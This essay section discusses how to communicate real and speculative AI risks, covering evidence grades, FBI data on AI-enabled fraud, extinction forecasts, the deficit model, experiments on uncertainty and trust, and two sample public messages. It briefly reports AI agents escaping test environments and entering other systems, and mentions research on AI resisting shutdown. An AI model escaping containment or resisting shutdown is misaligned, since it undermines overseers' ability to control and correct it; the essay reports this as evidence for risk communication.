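To detect an average effect of the explanation of 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment would need 3,140 people, 785 in each of the four cells, with half of the people getting the explanation. With that sample, it could detect a difference between the explanation's effects at the two failure rates only if the difference were at least 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people, about 12,600.

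## How to communicate real and speculative AI risks

People who explain AI to the public have to decide which dangers to mention before that experiment is done. The common rule of warning people about real risks and reassuring them about imagined ones is ambiguous, because "real" can mean that something has already happened, that it is likely, or that there is good evidence for it. The first meaning is too narrow for deciding what to warn people about. A house fire is a real risk even for someone whose house never burns down, and a warning about extinction would have to come before it happened.

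### Four grades of evidence

It is more useful to ask what kind of evidence there is for a risk:

| Grade | What supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | It has already hurt people | AI-assisted fraud |
| Test behaviour | Researchers have seen an AI system do it in a test | AI agents leaving test environments |
| Disputed forecast | Experts give arguments and estimates, but disagree | Large job losses; human extinction |
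| Fiction | Somebody made it up | A film computer that wakes up and declares war |

The evidence for AI-assisted fraud comes from victims' complaints. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in its nearly 25-year history to include a section on AI. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how scammers use AI to clone voices and make fake profiles, identity documents and videos. The size of the problem is less certain, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low.

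AI agents have also escaped developers' test environments, and in 2026 developers disclosed that some had then entered other computer systems. Tests like these show that a system can do something dangerous, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, because testers may try to provoke bad behaviour. Once an agent's actions affect people outside the test, the risk is starting to become documented harm.

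Job losses are both a real and a speculative risk. Some people have already lost work to AI, but forecasts of large losses across the whole economy are still disputed. These forecasts are also easy to misread. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that automation could displace up to 800 million workers by 2030. Many of those workers would find other jobs, so the estimate does not mean that 800 million people would be unemployed.

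Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was for a broader outcome that included permanent loss of human control.

A risk's grade can go up or down. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew to avoid being switched off. Researchers now test whether real AI systems resist shutdown. In August 1945, by contrast, an American scientist told the press that Hiroshima would be deadly to enter for 70 years. He withdrew the claim within days, and the serious danger from leftover radiation lasted weeks at most. Someone who called phone scams with cloned voices imaginary in 2010 would have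 described the evidence correctly but left people unprepared.

The grade of evidence also says nothing about expected harm. With 8 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' estimate gives an expected

0.38% × 8 billion = 30 million

deaths, and the experts' 3% gives 240 million. Weak evidence is a reason to be unsure of such figures, but not to replace them with zero.

### Should anyone try to reduce public fear?

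Some researchers want to reduce fear of AI so that people will accept it more confidently. They blame this fear mainly on poor education about AI, lack of experience with it, and news and films that focus on disasters. They recommend that developers explain their systems, schools and universities teach about AI, and individuals look for balanced news.

This position has some merit, because unjustified fear can do harm, for instance if patients refuse a medical test that would have found their cancer. Besides better publicity, its supporters want developers to reduce the risks and governments to hold developers accountable. However, they sometimes treat a 3% chance of extinction as reassuringly low, which makes sense only if one ignores how bad extinction would be. An explanation can also reassure people without making their trust any more justified, as when medical students who were given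 explanations became more confident in wrong diagnoses.

Others see concern as a reasonable response that companies and governments should answer. On this view, if people worry because nobody has independently checked a system, the remedy is to check it. This fits the widespread distrust of AI companies. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) argues that public opinion should help set the direction of AI policy, partly because it gives a voice to the people AI will affect. It also notes that some measures against AI risks will work only if the public understands and supports them.

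Public concern can be legitimate and still focus on the wrong risks. The German public rated the personal risk from AI deciding on loans about as high as the risk from AI destroying humanity. A government that set its priorities by such ratings alone could spend money on the wrong problems. It could instead take the public's values seriously, such as a wish for humans to make certain decisions, while checking the public's risk estimates against evidence.

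A third group thinks the public needs more warning, but its members disagree about which risks to warn of. Some warn of extinction. After the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that 96% of those who completed both surveys agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. But the audience was self-selected, and agreeing with a statement takes much less effort than acting on it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They favour more concrete warnings, which may be good advice for a campaign. But a warning that gets people to act doesn't necessarily give them an accurate picture of the risks, since a vivid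 but unlikely danger could also mobilize people very effectively.

The experiments on extinction headlines provide little evidence that such warnings make people neglect present harms, so there is no obvious need to choose between warning about fraud and warning about extinction. It seems better to judge a message by whether it brings people's expectations closer to the evidence, even if some of them end up more worried. This is a value judgement that someone who mainly wants to sell AI products or stop AI development may not share.

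### The deficit model

The plan to reduce fear through education relies on what researchers call the deficit model. According to this model, people oppose a technology because they don't know enough about it, so teaching them the facts should bring their views closer to those of experts.

Genetically modified (GM) food is a good test because most scientists agree it is safe to eat. In one Pew survey, 88% of scientists said so, compared with 37% of the public. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 US adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, then averaged the two ratings. Participants also rated their understanding of GM food and judged whether 15 scientific statements were true, such as that all plants and animals have DNA.

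People who were more opposed knew less science, as the deficit model predicts. But they also thought they understood GM food *better*. The published test statistics imply correlations with opposition of about

−4.72 / √(4.72² + 499) = −0.21

for tested knowledge and 0.29 for self-rated understanding. If people feared GM food because it seemed incomprehensible to them, the second correlation should have been negative.

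Fernbach and colleagues checked some other explanations for this pattern. It was the same when the questions about understanding came first, so it probably didn't arise because people claimed to understand GM food to justify the opposition they had just expressed. Food safety or health was the main reason for 73% of opponents, so most were not objecting mainly on moral grounds, which scientific knowledge would not address. The pattern also appeared for gene therapy, but not clearly for climate change, where political loyalties may matter more than knowledge.

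These findings don't show that teaching science would reduce opposition. Scores on the knowledge test accounted for only about 4% of the variation in opposition, and something else, such as an interest in science, could affect both. Fernbach and colleagues note that attempts to change people's minds through education have had limited success and sometimes backfired. They suggest that strong opponents may first need to notice the gaps in their knowledge. Asking people to explain how something works can expose such gaps, as it did with how judges and algorithms make decisions, but it might also make AI feel more opaque.

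The same pattern has not clearly appeared for AI, where self-rated knowledge was almost unrelated to concern. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can worry more about certain risks.

The deficit model has a more basic problem with AI, which is that experts have no agreed view to teach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked AI experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most over the years 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Each risk would have got

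3 / 24 = 12.5%

if the experts had chosen at random. They also put overreliance on AI and its unsafe use eighth among their concerns, though it was only 20th for severity. Education can still correct plain mistakes, such as the belief that a programmer wrote every answer a chatbot gives. But it can't bring the public into line with a consensus on extinction that doesn't exist.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

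Communicators often hide uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the official estimate of 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

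The table shows average ratings for the three topics combined, on seven-point scales.

| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, but neither of its effects on trust was significant. The vague statement reduced trust in the number by one point. Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague statement reduced it by 0.55. In an experiment on the live BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues showed some readers an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range did not significantly affect trust.

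Less encouragingly, people hardly noticed how *much* uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may need help telling a wide range from a narrow one.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either a current figure or a forecast, while a vague statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in both. The 2,309 participants in the UK saw either the current number of daily Covid-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. In another experiment, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range reduced trust in a hospitalization rate by 0.15 points out of seven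 and a vague statement reduced it by 0.26.

Kerr and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion may explain why vague statements do more damage. However, they cite another study in which giving a range around forecast Covid-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists generally, so the findings on ranges are not entirely consistent.

These findings apply more easily to fraud than to extinction. Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from their sample size, but estimates of extinction risk vary because experts disagree about how AI will develop and which arguments are sound. Sampling can't resolve those disagreements. Experts may also have encountered different arguments, so *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety research and how particular arguments changed their views.

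The experiments on ranges also measured trust, not concern. Their closest measure of concern was how the text made people feel, and in the first experiment neither way of expressing uncertainty had a significant effect on this. Similar experiments on AI risks are hard to find. The usual chatbot disclaimer, that AI can make mistakes, is the kind of vague statement that reduced trust in official statistics. But Zhou and colleagues showed the disclaimer to their control group, so their experiment can't measure the disclaimer's own effect.

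### Two sample messages

The first message is about a documented harm:

> Criminals use AI to copy voices and to make fake profiles, documents and videos. Americans reported losing $893 million to scams involving AI in 2025, mostly through fake investments. The full amount is unknown, because many victims don't report scams or can't tell that AI was involved. About 6 in 100 US adults were victims of some kind of financial scam that year, and an unknown share of those scams used AI. Criminals choose the targets, but banks, phone companies and AI developers can make scams harder to carry out. A call, video or online profile alone is never a good enough reason to send money. It's safer to contact the person or company first, using a number you found yourself. If you have lost money, you can report it to your bank, the police and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

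The emphasis on investments comes from the FBI's figures, in which investment scams accounted for $632 million (71%) of the $893 million in reported losses. A message only about callers who imitate a grandchild would miss most of those losses. The advice to report a scam follows AARP, an organization for older Americans.

The likelihood was harder to choose because the two sources differ by a factor of about 670. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) gives 6 in 100, or 15 million people, but covers scams with and without AI. The FBI's 22,364 complaints amount to about one for every 11,000 adults. The true figure for AI scams is probably somewhere between the two. The message gives the higher figure, with an explanation of what it includes, because the lower one counts only people who complained and could make readers careless. Gallup also found that victims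 lost $500 or less in 56% of scams, so the typical loss is much smaller than the $40,000 average in the FBI's complaints.

The second message is about a disputed forecast:

> Some experts think future AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, while others think this is very unlikely. AI systems have already got out of some test environments, but nobody knows whether people could control much more powerful systems. In 2022 and 2023, the typical estimate of the risk ranged from about 0.4% to 5% across groups of experts and forecasters, and some experts give much higher figures. AI has advanced a great deal since then. A few companies decide how quickly to build these systems, and governments can set rules for them. You can ask your elected representatives what safety tests they would require before a company releases a powerful new system.

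The estimates in this message cover slightly different risks, since only the lower one is limited to extinction by 2100. A longer message should explain the difference.

Some of the choices in the two messages have experimental support, but many do not:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Give numbers instead of just saying that the risk is uncertain | Ranges cost less trust than vague statements in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues |
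| Point out how wide the range for extinction is | Readers barely reacted when van der Bles and colleagues doubled a range |
| Describe the harm, not how the AI works | Messages about harm changed people's views without explaining the technology; leaving out the explanation is partly judgement |
| Say who is in control | Germans most often chose human control as the priority for governing AI; the effect of mentioning it in a message is a guess |
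| Report both sides of the dispute about extinction | Judgement |
| Mention test behaviour next to the forecast | Judgement; it is relevant evidence, but readers may take it as proof |
| Leave out that even developers cannot fully explain their models | Judgement; it helps explain why control is uncertain, but needs more space |
| End with something the reader can do | Judgement |

Mentioning test behaviour is probably the riskiest of these choices. Readers could conclude that an AI system that escapes a test is already close to threatening humanity, although the two require very different skills and circumstances. But leaving it out would hide some of the best evidence that AI is hard to control. An experiment could compare the message with and without the sentence about test behaviour.

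Any test of the messages should ask people, before and after reading, how large they think the risk is and how worried they are. A reader who thought scammers defrauded half of all adults every year should become less worried, and one who thought it never happened should become more worried, so average concern might not change even if the message worked for both.
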